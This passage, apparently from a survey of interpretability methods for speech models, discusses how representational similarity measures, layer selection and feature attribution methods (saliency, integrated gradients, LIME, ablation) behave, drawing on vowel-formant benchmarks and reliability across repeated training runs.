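Linear CKA between two unrelated representations, each with 768 independent dimensions, is about 0.88 for 100 items and 0.07 for 10,000. The dimensions of a real layer are correlated, so the inflation is usually smaller. A debiased version of CKA removes most of it, although *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) points out that no estimator of CKA is unbiased.

Plain CCA has a worse version of this problem. If a researcher represents each of 28 vowels by an average vector with 1,024 dimensions, CCA can nearly always find directions that correlate perfectly with any other description of the vowels, including random numbers.

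One safeguard is to shuffle the pairing of items between the two spaces and recalculate the score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) does this many times and takes a high percentile of the shuffled scores as the new zero point, while a perfect score stays at 1. This corrects for the fact that wider and deeper models tend to score higher. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) uses a similar control for text models in different languages, comparing translated sentence pairs with shuffled pairs. For speech, beating the shuffled score still doesn't show which property two layers share, which could be the words, the speaker or the length of the recording.

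### Vowel acoustics as an external reference

Most studies of similarity measures can show that two choices lead to different answers, but not which answer is wrong. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, used vowel formants as an independent reference. They asked whether pretrained models arrange vowels in a way that matches their formants more closely than ordinary spectral features do, and how much the answer depends on the researcher's choices.

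They used recordings of read sentences in 15 languages, which ranged from 5 vowel categories (Spanish) to 28 (English). They located the vowels by forced alignment and measured the formants with Praat, a phonetics program. For each category, they averaged the model's vectors and took the median of the formants. They then used RSA to compare the cosine distances between the vectors with the Euclidean distances between the formants.

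They did this for 27 representations, including untrained networks and an image model that received spectrograms as pictures. The scores below are medians over the 15 languages.

| Representation | RSA with the formants |
|---|---|
| The reference compared with itself | 1.00 |
| 8 pretrained speech and audio models | 0.90 |
| 3 kinds of spectral features | 0.85 |
| 4 neural audio codecs, which compress sound | 0.84 |
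| The first four formants, used as features | 0.76 |
| 9 randomly initialised speech models | 0.50 |
| 1 image model, at two frame rates | 0.33 |

The 0.90 would be hard to interpret without the other rows. Khaous and Wisniewski express differences as a percentage of the gap between the untrained models (0.50) and exact recovery of the reference (1.00). The pretrained models score 0.047 higher than the spectral features, which is 9.4% of that gap. The corresponding figure is 8.7% for CKA, on its own scale, and 6.7% for Procrustes distance, so all three measures support the same conclusion about pretraining.

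The scores also depend on details of the procedure. The first four formants score only 0.76, even though they include the two that define the reference. Adding formants and calculating distance differently are enough to change the order, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the information is missing.

### Which vowels and which recordings

Khaous and Wisniewski tested the effect of the condition set by drawing 500 random sets of English vowels at each of several sizes. For each set, they calculated how far HuBERT Large outscored one kind of spectral feature.

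| Number of vowels | Average gap | Standard deviation across sets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| All 28 | 0.059 | – |

The gap depended heavily on which vowels were chosen, though its average barely changed with the number of vowels. Two researchers who each picked five vowels at random would report gaps that differed by 0.146 on average, more than twice the average gap of 0.0545. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, the spectral features would perform better in about 35% of the five-vowel sets.

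Random sets include some that no researcher would choose, such as five vowels that sound nearly alike. Khaous and Wisniewski therefore repeated the calculation using only sets whose vowels were about as spread out as those of real languages. The standard deviation for five vowels fell from 0.144 to 0.113, which is still twice the gap.

Part of this variation comes from using so few vowels. Five vowels give only ten distances, so one change in their order can move the score noticeably. Larger sets also vary less because they overlap; any two sets of 20 out of 28 vowels share at least 12. Even with 14 vowels, though, the middle half of the gaps spans 0.053, almost as much as the gap itself. Four statistics that describe how well a set covers the vowel space explained only 10% of the variation, so researchers should list the categories they used rather than summarise them.

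Researchers also merge categories that are hard to tell apart. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised scores by 0.077 on average, but by 0.123 for the six weakest representations and only 0.028 for the six strongest. A strong self-supervised model's lead over its untrained counterparts shrank from 0.317 to 0.224. Both inventories are defensible descriptions of English. The larger follows the aligner's phone list, and the smaller groups vowels by the sets of words in which they occur.

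Researchers also have to decide which recordings of a vowel to include. They often leave out very short vowels because their formants are hard to measure. In Polish, the only language where the spectral features were ahead, raising the minimum vowel duration from 0 to 100 milliseconds reduced their lead from 0.047 to 0.002.

Khaous and Wisniewski predicted that the minimum duration would matter most in Russian, which shortens many unstressed vowels. Russian lost the most recordings, but the comparison changed more in three other languages. Across the 15 languages, the bias in which vowels were discarded was barely correlated with the effect on the gap (0.12). Repeating the analysis with several thresholds is therefore safer than guessing which languages need it.

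### Which rankings survive

A choice can change the models' scores without changing their ranking. Khaous and Wisniewski tested this by correlating the rankings produced by different choices, where a correlation of 1 means the order stays the same.

| What changes | Ranking of all representations | Ranking without untrained and image models | Ranking of languages by the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum duration, 0 or 100 ms | 0.92 (8 representations) | – | 0.51 |
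| Euclidean or cosine distance | 0.93 | – | 0.52 |
| Which 14 English vowels | 0.93 | 0.84 | – |
| Which 5 English vowels | 0.54 | 0.31 | – |

Model rankings are mostly stable, but partly because the comparison includes untrained networks, which nearly always rank low. With only five vowels, the ranking is unreliable, especially if the comparison excludes the untrained and image models. This problem affects real studies, since Spanish has exactly five vowels in this corpus, Mandarin has seven and Polish has eight.

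Rankings of languages are much less reliable. Changing either the minimum duration or the distance measure rearranged them substantially. With only 15 languages, the correlations of 0.51 and 0.52 are uncertain, and their 95% intervals run from about zero to almost 0.9. This is weak evidence about how unstable such rankings are, but it is a good reason not to claim from a single analysis that a model represents one language better than another.

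The results on selecting and merging vowels come only from English, because no other language in the sample had enough categories to test many alternatives. For most of the other choices, including the minimum duration and the distance measure, the intervals for the effect on the average gap include zero. Only vowel selection clearly had a larger effect than the other choices.

Formant measurements also contain errors. When Khaous and Wisniewski calculated the reference separately from two halves of each language's recordings, the results agreed almost perfectly, with a median reliability of 0.997. But the reference may still be invalid, because if the software mistakes one resonance for another in the same way every time, both halves will contain the error.

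Khaous and Wisniewski also found an error in their calculations. They had stored the average vectors in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. In untrained networks, some vectors point in almost the same direction, so rounding determined the order of the smallest distances. Switching to double precision changed one score from 0.794 to 0.891, but none of the conclusions changed. Researchers who use untrained models as a baseline for RSA should calculate the distances in double precision.

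### Comparing the measures on speech models

In the vowel study, the choice among RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance mattered less than the choice of vowels. The choice of measure can matter more when researchers ask which layer contains a property. Pasad (2025), in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, compared the measures on the Base and Large versions of wav2vec2, HuBERT and data2vec. For each layer, Pasad calculated how strongly the vectors relate to 39 phones, 500 words and a set of semantic attributes of words.

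Phones and words are labels rather than vectors, so Pasad converted each label into a list of zeros with a single one. The comparison also included two methods designed for labels. One was a linear classifier. The other was mutual information, which sorts a layer's vectors into clusters and measures how much the cluster reveals about the label:

MI = Σ *p*(cluster, label) × log [*p*(cluster, label) / (*p*(cluster) × *p*(label))]

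All the measures showed similar trends across layers for words in wav2vec2 Base, but they disagreed for phones in data2vec Base. There, CCA had two peaks and the linear classifier followed a similar pattern, while mutual information, CKA and Procrustes distance peaked at layer 4 and then declined. A researcher using CKA would conclude that the later layers lose phone information, even though a linear classifier can still decode it easily from those layers.

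The measures also had different weaknesses:

- CKA never exceeded 0.4 for phones and words or 0.2 for meaning, so it was hard to tell what counts as a high score.
- Procrustes distance failed for meaning. Its similarity scores were near zero in every layer and sometimes negative, which should be impossible.
- Mutual information depends on the number of clusters. If every vector has its own cluster, the normalised score is 1 for any representation.
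- The strongest single correlation from CCA was high in every layer for phones and words, so only an average over several directions was informative.
- Linear classifiers scored well across many layers, which made it harder to distinguish between them. They also took longer to train. On an ordinary processor, one run took 85 seconds for words, compared with 4 seconds for PWCCA and less than 1 second for CKA.

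Pasad recommends PWCCA, partly because it best predicted how useful a layer would be. To measure usefulness, Pasad froze each model and trained a separate system on each layer for four tasks: phone recognition, speech transcription, and two tasks that classify what a speaker wants. PWCCA and the linear classifier correlated better with task performance than CKA and mutual information did. PWCCA was better than the linear classifier for comparing models, because layers with equally high classification accuracy could differ in task performance.

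The studies in which CCA did poorly compared two networks, where CCA can count shared noise as similarity. Pasad instead compared a layer with phone labels. Ignoring variance was an advantage there, because the directions that separate phones may account for little of the layer's variation. In this use, CCA resembles a linear probe. It fits directions to labelled data, so it needs plenty of examples and can overfit. Pasad used cross-validation to guard against this and found the same trends across layers without it.

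PWCCA had failures too. Its phone scores predicted performance poorly across all six models, mainly because of data2vec. Two layers of wav2vec2 Large had fairly high CCA scores of about 0.6, but the speech recognisers that Pasad trained on them failed to learn the task.

### Choosing and reporting the best layer

Studies often report each model's score at its best layer. This gives models with many layers an advantage, because some of the variation between layers is chance. Suppose all 25 layers of a model have a true score of 0.85, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest score will be about 0.89 on average. A spectral feature has no layers to choose from, so if its true score is also 0.85, the model will appear to lead by about 0.04 on average.

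Khaous and Wisniewski estimate that this kind of selection accounts for 46% of the median gap between pretrained models and spectral features in their study, or about 0.026 of 0.056. They are less clear about individual models. They say in the main text that none of 32 paired comparisons survive a change of protocol, but in an appendix they say that no baseline seriously challenges a speech model under either protocol. The 46% figure is therefore better evidence that the gap is inflated than that any particular model has no advantage.

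They recommend comparing models at the same relative depth, such as a quarter of the way through. This avoids selecting each model's best layer, but may put a model at a disadvantage if its vowel information is at a different depth. In their study, the best-scoring layers ranged from the input to the first layer up to layer 8. Researchers can instead choose each model's layer using some of the recordings and score it on the rest. This still lets each model use its best layer, but removes the advantage of layers that scored well by chance.

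The effect was more visible on a set of artificial images whose correct arrangement is known exactly. With each of three trained vision models at its best layer, simple baselines were competitive in one of 12 comparisons. At matched depth, the baselines were competitive in five, and raw pixels outscored all three models.

If a researcher reports the highest similarity over all pairs of layers in two models, each shuffled baseline must also use the highest score over all pairs. Otherwise, the real score has an unfair advantage. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that this correction can reverse a trend across model sizes without any change in the representations, so researchers should report both the uncorrected and corrected scores.

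Choosing a layer for practical use is a different problem, because the goal is good performance. Pasad found that the best single layer did at least as well as a learned combination of all layers on most tasks. For tasks that depend on meaning, the best single layer was always among the three with the highest CCA scores for words. For transcribing speech and recognising phones, it was among the top six for both words and phones, which only halves the options in a 12-layer model.

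The full rankings give stronger evidence. Over ten combinations of task and model, the CCA scores for words had an average rank correlation of 0.90 with task performance. The weights a system learned for combining all the layers had a correlation of only 0.66, even though it learned them for that specific task. A large weight is therefore an unreliable sign that a layer is useful on its own.

Pasad also used the layer trends to change how a model is fine-tuned. In wav2vec2 Base, the last few layers contained less phone and word information than the middle ones, and they changed most during fine-tuning for speech recognition. This suggested that their pretrained weights were a poor starting point. Giving the last three layers random weights before fine-tuning on ten minutes of speech reduced the word error rate on clean test recordings from 49.0% to 44.1%. With ten hours of speech and only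 the last layer replaced, the error rate fell less, from 11.3% to 10.9%.

The same approach didn't work for deciding where to insert small trainable modules in HuBERT. After training with modules in every layer, CCA showed large changes only in the last three layers. But the best combinations of four or more modules also included some in the lowest layers.

### What a similarity score is relative to

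The meaning of a similarity score also depends on the models used for comparison. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) used RSA to look for traces of a language that a model no longer recognises. The study was inspired by people adopted from abroad as children, who may retain some sensitivity to the sounds of a language they can no longer speak.

Plantinga and colleagues trained a speech recogniser on German and then only on French. After 4,000 French updates, it correctly predicted only 25.9% of the next word pieces in German transcripts, about the same as when they scrambled the audio representations (25.4%). They then gave the model 500 German recordings, averaged each recording's vectors over time, and used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare the model's layers with those of a model trained only on German.

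The resulting correlation has no obvious zero. Even models trained on different languages organise recordings somewhat alike, because they have the same architecture and languages share many sounds. Plantinga and colleagues therefore measured where the score fell between two reference points. The lower one was the similarity between a French-only and a German-only model, and the upper one was the similarity between two models trained on the same language from different random starting points:

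trace = (RSA(switched model, German model) − lower) / (upper − lower)

For example, if the lower point were 0.60 and the upper point 0.90, a score of 0.625 would give a trace of 8.3%. The average measured in the first four layers was also 8.3%, with a 95% interval from 2.9% to 13.7%. With a French-only model as the baseline, this looks like a trace of German.

Plantinga and colleagues also trained models on English before switching them to French, and the results make that conclusion less certain. These models had never received any German but still had a trace of 6.3% (interval 2.4% to 10.2%). Most of the apparent trace of German could therefore come from sounds that German shares with English. The intervals overlap so much that RSA can't show whether exposure to German itself added anything.

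The upper reference point also affects the percentage. For some language pairs, it was so close to the lower one that dividing by their difference gave unstable results, so Plantinga and colleagues divided by 1 − lower instead in the analysis that varied how long the first language lasted. In the example above, this would lower the trace from 8.3% to 6.3% even though the models are the same, so percentages from the two analyses aren't comparable.

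Retraining the models on German separated the two explanations. Models that had started with German reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than French-only models and 12.8% fewer (interval 10.9% to 14.8%) than models that had started with English. The comparison with English-first models is much stronger evidence of a lasting effect of German than the RSA scores, because those models had also learned an earlier language and switched.

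To find where the advantage came from, Plantinga and colleagues swapped groups of layers between the German-first and French-only models. They gave the models 2,000 more updates on French to adjust, then trained them on German again. Swapping the first four layers left the smallest difference in learning speed, which suggests that most of the advantage was in the same layers where RSA had found the trace.

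## Feature attribution: choosing the unit of speech and repeating the measurement

Feature attribution scores the parts of one recording by their contribution to a model's output, whereas probes and similarity measures describe layers. The scores depend on the algorithm, the form of the input and the size of the units scored. A researcher can check their reliability by training the same classifier several times and comparing the scores across versions.

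### Four algorithms

Saliency is the simplest of the four standard algorithms. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, proposed it for images. It treats the model as roughly linear near the input *x*:

*S*(*x*) ≈ **w** · *x* + *b*, where **w** = ∂*S*/∂*x*

Here *S* is the score for one class. For each input value, the gradient **w** gives the change in the score per unit of change in that value. Simonyan and colleagues ranked pixels by the absolute value of the gradient, which takes a single backward pass to compute. But when a model is confident, its score may barely change in response to tiny changes in the input, so the gradient can be near zero even for the evidence that decided the answer.

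Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, addressed this with integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline *x*′ to the real input:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

For audio, the baseline is usually silence. As α goes from 0 to 1, the recording fades in from silence to full volume. The scores add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), the difference between the model's output for the recording and for silence. In practice, we approximate the integral by averaging over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate it to within 5%, and they recommend checking that the scores add up to the difference in output.

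LIME needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the input into units that can be on or off. They switch off random combinations of units, run the model on each altered input *z*, and fit a linear model *g* that predicts the outputs from which units were on. They choose the weights of *g* to minimise

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))², where π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²)

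*D* is the distance between the original and the altered input, so alterations close to the original count more. The weights of *g* are the attribution scores.

Feature ablation removes one unit at a time and records how much the output falls:

score of unit *i* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without unit *i*)

The algorithms can disagree even when they all work as intended. Suppose a speaker says "heat" twice, and a classifier needs only one occurrence to detect the word. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the volumes of the two occurrences, from 0 to 1, the classifier's score might be min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂).

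| Algorithm | Calculation for the first "heat" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | With both words at full volume, a tiny change has no effect | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second | 0.5 |
| LIME, all four combinations weighted equally | The average output is 1 with the word and 0.5 without it | 0.5 |
| Feature ablation | The other "heat" keeps the output at 1 | 0 |

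The second "heat" gets the same scores. Researchers can also ablate several units together, as the survey *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (2023) describes. Silencing both words at once lowers the output by 1.

### The form of the input

A researcher can attribute a wav2vec2 classifier's output to the waveform, to a spectrogram, or to the output of the convolutional feature extractor. *Explaining Speech Classification Models with Feature Attribution* (Shen, 2025) provides a tutorial notebook that can switch between all three for one classifier. For one second of speech, the feature extractor outputs 49 frames of 512 numbers each, which gives 25,088 values to score, compared with 16,000 for the waveform.

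Wav2vec2 takes a waveform as input, not a spectrogram. In their study of reliability, Shen and colleagues therefore placed an inverse Fourier transform, which converts a spectrogram back into sound, in front of the model. They could then calculate attribution scores for each frequency at each moment without training a different model.

The form of the input can determine whether an explanation looks concentrated or diffuse. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) used several ways to attribute the predictions of a model that recognizes spoken digits from waveforms. Relevance was spread fairly evenly over time but more concentrated in frequency.

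### The unit of speech

Attribution methods can score single samples, frames, phones or words. They can also score units that are not stretches of time. For example, SPES, which *Echoes of Phonetics* (2025) applies to speech recognition, groups the cells of a spectrogram by energy, which separates harmonics from noise, and perturbs each group.

A researcher can score a longer unit of speech by combining fine-grained scores or by perturbing the whole unit directly. *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026) uses the first method, averaging gradient-based scores within each phone to explain a detector of fake speech.

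Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, perturbed whole words. They used a wav2vec2 model that identifies the action, object and location in spoken commands, and silenced one word at a time. For "Turn up the bedroom heat", the probability of each correct answer fell by these amounts:

| Answer | Turn | up | the | bedroom | heat |
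|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action: increase | 0.250 | 0.545 | 0.260 | 0.139 | 0.021 |
| Object: heat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.550 |
| Location: bedroom | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.087 | 0.997 | 0.323 |

In each row, the word a person would expect has the highest score. The scores for the action add up to 1.215, although a probability can't fall by more than 1. Each ablation starts from the full recording, so the losses can overlap, whereas integrated gradients divides up a fixed total. The score of 0.260 for "the" is harder to explain. Part of the word "up" may lie beyond its aligned boundary, or the silence may have affected the model.

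Adding up the scores for short spans of a word can give a very different result from silencing the whole word. Suppose a word lasts 400 milliseconds and a classifier can recognise it from any half of the audio. Silencing any one of its 40 spans of 10 milliseconds has no effect, so the 40 scores add up to 0. Silencing the whole word might lower the probability by 0.9. Positive and negative scores can also cancel out. If two values in a frame have scores of +0.5 and −0.5, the frame's total is 0 even if both values matter.

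Short units also make LIME harder to use. Five words have 2⁵ = 32 combinations of on and off, but a two-second clip divided into 10-millisecond spans has 2²⁰⁰. LIME can test only a tiny share of these and has to estimate 200 weights from that sample.

### Measuring agreement across nine training runs

Shen and colleagues measured how much these choices affect reliability. They fine-tuned wav2vec2-base nine times for each of three tasks, changing only the random seed. For gender and speaker identification, they used 301 recordings from each of 40 speakers in the Common Voice corpus, with an 80/20 split between training and testing. For intent classification, they used Fluent Speech Commands, the dataset in the example above. They kept the convolutional feature extractor fixed, so all nine versions of a classifier received identical features.

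They then applied the four algorithms to the same test recordings in every version. For LIME and feature ablation on the waveform, the finest units were spans of 10 milliseconds, because shorter ones would have taken too much computation. For each pair of runs, they calculated the share of the top 20% of scores that the two had in common:

agreement = average over recordings of |top 20% in run *i* ∩ top 20% in run *j*| / |top 20% in run *i*|

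In a recording with 50 frames, each run marks 10. If two runs share five of these, their agreement is 5/10 = 0.5. Two random selections would share 10 × 10/50 = 2 frames on average, so chance agreement is 0.2. Shen and colleagues estimated chance agreement by shuffling the scores. Nine runs give 9 × 8/2 = 36 pairs, but the pairs are not independent. Each run belongs to eight of them, so one unusual run would lower eight of the 36 agreement values.

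The classifiers themselves were nearly perfect, with accuracies from 99.0% to 99.9%. Their attributions agreed much less:

- Without any combining of scores, median agreement was below 0.6 for nearly every combination of algorithm, input and task. The exception was integrated gradients on the convolutional features for gender, at about 0.7, and its values varied widely between pairs.
- LIME was barely above chance in most cases at this fine resolution, while integrated gradients was generally the most reliable. The choice of algorithm usually mattered more than the form of the input.
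- Adding up scores by frame or averaging them by word made little difference. Even for intent classification, where particular words should decide the answer, agreement stayed below about 0.6.
- Perturbing whole words directly gave much higher agreement for intent classification, and the form of the input then mattered less. This was the only condition that Shen and colleagues considered acceptably reliable.

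Averaging by word hardly improved agreement between runs, which helps to rule out small shifts in time as the cause of the low agreement. If one run marked frames 10 to 19 of a recording and another marked frames 15 to 24, agreement would be only 0.5, although both sets of frames might fall within the same word. Averaging by word should remove the effect of such shifts. Shen and colleagues suggest that the effects of single fine-grained units are too small and noisy to rank.

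Rankings of whole words are easier to reproduce. In Pastor and colleagues' example, silencing "bedroom" lowered the probability of the location by 0.997 and silencing the next most important word lowered it by 0.323, so moderate noise would not change which word comes first. Chance agreement can also be higher for short commands. The top 20% of a five-word command is one word, and if the calculation also marks one word in the three-word command "Fetch the newspaper", two random choices match a third of the time. Agreement between word scores should therefore be compared with the agreement obtained after shuffling them, not with the 0.2 expected by chance for long lists of frames.

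Within intent classification, agreement was lower for the location than for the action or object. Shen and colleagues suggest that the three subtasks may differ in how many redundant words they can rely on. Agreement may also be lower because many commands have no location. The correct location is "none" for four of the five sample commands printed in Shen's tutorial, so there is no word to highlight, as with the absent tone in the earlier example.

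Evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment on text. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained a language model to separate sentences containing "John" from sentences containing "James". They compared 100 versions, all with 100% accuracy, by correlating each version's word scores with the average of the others. The correlation was close to 1. When they replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked the other class, the correlation for that class fell to about 0.7. Calculating agreement separately for spoken commands with and without a location would show whether the same happens in speech.

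### Agreement that comes from the recording

Integrated gradients may show relatively high agreement partly because each score contains the factor *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ, the difference between the recording and silence, which is the same in all nine runs. Loud parts of a recording can therefore get large scores whatever the model has learned.

Suppose 20 of a recording's 50 frames are loud and the other 30 are quiet, with scores near zero. If two runs each pick 10 of the loud frames at random, they will share 10 × 10/20 = 5 frames on average. Agreement is then 0.5, although the models have nothing in common except higher scores for loud frames. The shuffled baseline stays at 0.2 because shuffling spreads the large scores across all 50 frames.

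Shen and colleagues use the same recordings for gender and speaker identification, which allows a better baseline. A researcher could measure how closely the attributions for a gender classifier and a speaker classifier agree on the same clip. If they agreed nearly as closely as the attributions for two gender classifiers, most of the agreement would come from the recording or from cues that both tasks share.

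### Why gender and speaker cues behave differently

In the command example, the location depends mainly on one word, but a speaker's gender affects the whole recording. One of the main cues to gender is fundamental frequency (the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, heard as pitch), which is present in every vowel and many consonants. Because this cue is spread across so many frames, small differences between training runs can decide which ones rank highest, as with the continuous hum described earlier. The same is true of many cues to a speaker's identity.

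Perturbing whole words doesn't solve this problem, because each word contains the speaker's voice. The value of about 0.7 for gender doesn't show that integrated gradients solves it either, because the units were single convolutional features, not moments in time. The runs may have identified the same features as important out of the 512, or the shared factor in the formula may have raised the value.

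Frequency may be a more suitable unit for such cues. *FreqRISE* (2024) masks random frequencies instead of random moments, on the expectation that evidence about gender is concentrated in particular frequencies, while evidence about spoken digits depends on both frequency and time. *AudioMNIST* (2018) found that a gender classifier trained on spectrograms relied mainly on differences in the lower frequencies. Neither result shows that frequency scores would agree across training runs, and Shen and colleagues leave frequency attribution for future work.

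Pastor and colleagues also altered the pitch, speed, background noise and reverberation of whole recordings of spoken commands, and averaged the effect of each change on the probability of the correct answer. Adding noise lowered the probability of the correct action by 0.59 on average, while changing the pitch lowered it by no more than 0.04. For a gender classifier, measuring the effect of pitch would probably be more informative than ranking frames.

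### Whether the runs use the same cues

Low agreement counts against an attribution method only if the models rely on the same parts of the recording. Shen and colleagues assume that they do, because all nine start from the same pretrained model and reach similarly high accuracy. To support this assumption, they measured how often the models gave the same answers, using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

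| Task | Accuracy | Kappa, all test recordings | Kappa, recordings where at least one run erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.356 |
| Speaker | 99.0% | 0.983 | 0.677 |
| Action | 99.7% | 0.997 | 0.520 |
| Object | 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.602 |
| Location | 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.591 |

The last column suggests that the runs are not interchangeable, though the value of 0.356 is weaker evidence of this than it looks. The gender test set has about 2,408 recordings, so each run made only two or three errors. The figure therefore depends on a few dozen recordings at most, and these are the ones on which the runs were most likely to disagree. If one of the nine runs errs on a recording, 28 of the 36 pairs of runs still agree. With two equally common labels, kappa is then (28/36 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.56. If two runs err, it is 0.22. The reported value could arise if only one or two runs erred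 on most of these recordings.

Even runs with high agreement on the other recordings may rely on different cues, because the redundant cues that make the task easy also give the runs more ways to differ. One gender classifier might use pitch and another the resonances of the vocal tract, and both could answer correctly nearly every time.

Watson, Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, drew the opposite conclusion from a similar experiment on images. They retrained networks with different random seeds, orders of the training data and other settings, then trained a second classifier to tell two networks' attributions apart. If this classifier did no better than chance, they scored the attributions as fully consistent. Average consistency was about 33% for neural networks and 94% for kernel methods, a simpler kind of classifier. They concluded that the inconsistency comes from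 the networks, which they suspect learn accidental patterns that change from run to run. Their measure is stricter than Shen and colleagues', because a classifier can detect small systematic differences even when the attributions rank the same features highest.

Repeating an attribution on one fixed model shows how much variation comes from the attribution algorithm's randomness. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on the same data point and the same model, and the three features it selected sometimes changed. Some of LIME's low agreement on speech may therefore come from its random sampling. By contrast, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) used a different attribution method on data about online students and found that changing the model's seed caused much more variation than changing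 the explanation method's seed.

Saliency, integrated gradients and feature ablation involve no random sampling, so they give the same scores every time for the same model, recording and settings. If their scores differ across runs, the difference must come from the models. That difference may still be unimportant. Two classifiers can rely equally on the same word but have different gradients at individual samples, and a method that magnifies such details is not useful for finding the word.

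### An experiment to separate the two explanations

A researcher could use planted cues to tell whether attributions differ because the method is unstable or because the models differ. The earlier example of the planted tone could be extended to two groups of "question" and "statement" classifiers. In the first group's training data, every question contains a 0.2-second tone, while a 0.2-second cough occurs equally often in both classes. For the second group, the tone and the cough swap roles. Every test clip lasts one second and contains both sounds at different times. The researcher would remove each sound in turn to confirm that the first group depends only on the tone and the second only on the cough.

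Each sound fills 10 of the clip's 50 frames, which is exactly the top 20%. An ideal method would therefore give an agreement of 1 between classifiers in the same group and 0 between classifiers in different groups.

| Agreement within a group | Agreement between groups | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The method is stable and reflects the cue that each model uses |
| Low | Low | The method is unstable, because models with the same cue get different scores |
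| High | High | The scores follow the recording, not the model |

High agreement between classifiers trained on the same planted cue would not be enough to validate an attribution method, because a method that always marked the loudest sound could also produce it. Loncour and colleagues' results suggest that attributions can be stable across training runs when a single word decides the answer. A tone is just as easy to locate, so success with one would be weak evidence that the method works for gender or speaker identity. For those tasks, the researcher could train the two groups of classifiers on continuous hums at different frequencies and compare the scores for frequency bands.

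Existing classifiers need a different test, because nobody knows which cues they use. The researcher can silence the frames marked for run A and measure the effect on both A and B, then do the same with the frames marked for B. If silencing each set affects its own run much more than the other, the runs probably rely on different evidence. If silencing either set affects both runs equally, the runs probably share redundant evidence and the attributions picked different parts of it. If silencing either set has no more effect than silencing randomly chosen frames, the attributions have probably failed to find what the models use, although redundant evidence elsewhere in the recording could produce the same result.

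## Feature attribution: testing whether the highlighted speech mattered

A model might not have used a word even if the attribution method highlighted that word in every training run. Researchers check whether it did by comparing the highlighted audio with the part of the recording that should contain the evidence, or by changing the highlighted audio and measuring the effect on the output. Both kinds of test can reject a correct explanation or accept a wrong one.

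### Finding a phoneme in a sentence

In *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023) ran an early test on TIMIT, a corpus of read English. Linguists had marked the start and end of every phoneme by hand, so the location of each phoneme was known. The researchers transcribed the same sentence from each of the corpus's 630 speakers, using a phoneme recogniser built with the Kaldi toolkit, and asked which part of the audio each phoneme in the transcript depended on.

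To answer this, they adapted LIME, setting the samples in chosen segments to zero and recording whether the phoneme still appeared in the transcript. Plain LIME masked hand-annotated segments anywhere in the sentence. LIME-WS masked only those within a short window. LIME-TS also used a window but cut the audio into equal slices of 70 milliseconds.

| Method | Annotated segment ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
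|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LIME | 40% | 62% | 67% |
| LIME-WS | 49% | 76% | 83% |
| LIME-TS | 86% | 96% | 97% |

Random rankings put the right segment first at most about 3% of the time, so all three methods found real information. The differences between the methods are harder to interpret.

Part of the rise from 49% to 86% may come from the scoring rule. Wu and colleagues counted a success if any slice overlapping the annotated segment ranked first, and they report that nearly 40% of segments overlap more than one slice, usually two. If the rule made all of these segments successes, they would account for 40 of the 86 percentage points, and the other 60% of segments would need a success rate of 77% to account for the remaining 46. That is still far above 49%, so the rule alone would not explain the rise.

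However, the 40% figure looks low. The average annotated segment lasts 78 milliseconds, and a segment longer than 70 milliseconds can't fit inside one slice. Even a 50-millisecond segment at a random position crosses a boundary 50/70 = 71% of the time. If the true share were 80%, the same calculation would give the remaining 20% of segments a success rate of only 30% (6 points out of 20), and the rule could account for the whole rise. Counting only the slice with the largest overlap would show whether it does.

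The window may also raise the score. Wu and colleagues introduced it because distant audio is unlikely to affect a phoneme, which is reasonable, but a method then gets credit for choosing nearby audio. If a sentence has 35 segments and the window allows high scores only for the seven around the phoneme, a random choice among those seven would be right 14% of the time, compared with 3% for a random choice among all 35. The random baseline should therefore use the same window.

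An explanation can be correct even if it highlights a segment outside the annotation. Neighbouring phonemes blend into each other, and a phoneme language model can help a recogniser by estimating which phonemes are likely to follow one another. If the recogniser identified a mumbled vowel from the consonants around it, a valid explanation would highlight those consonants, but this test would count that as an error. The scores also depend on the recogniser. Plain LIME ranked the annotated segment first for 42% of male speakers' phonemes and 35% of female speakers' phonemes. Wu and colleagues attribute this gap to training data that was 70% male.

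### Faithfulness scores and deletion tests

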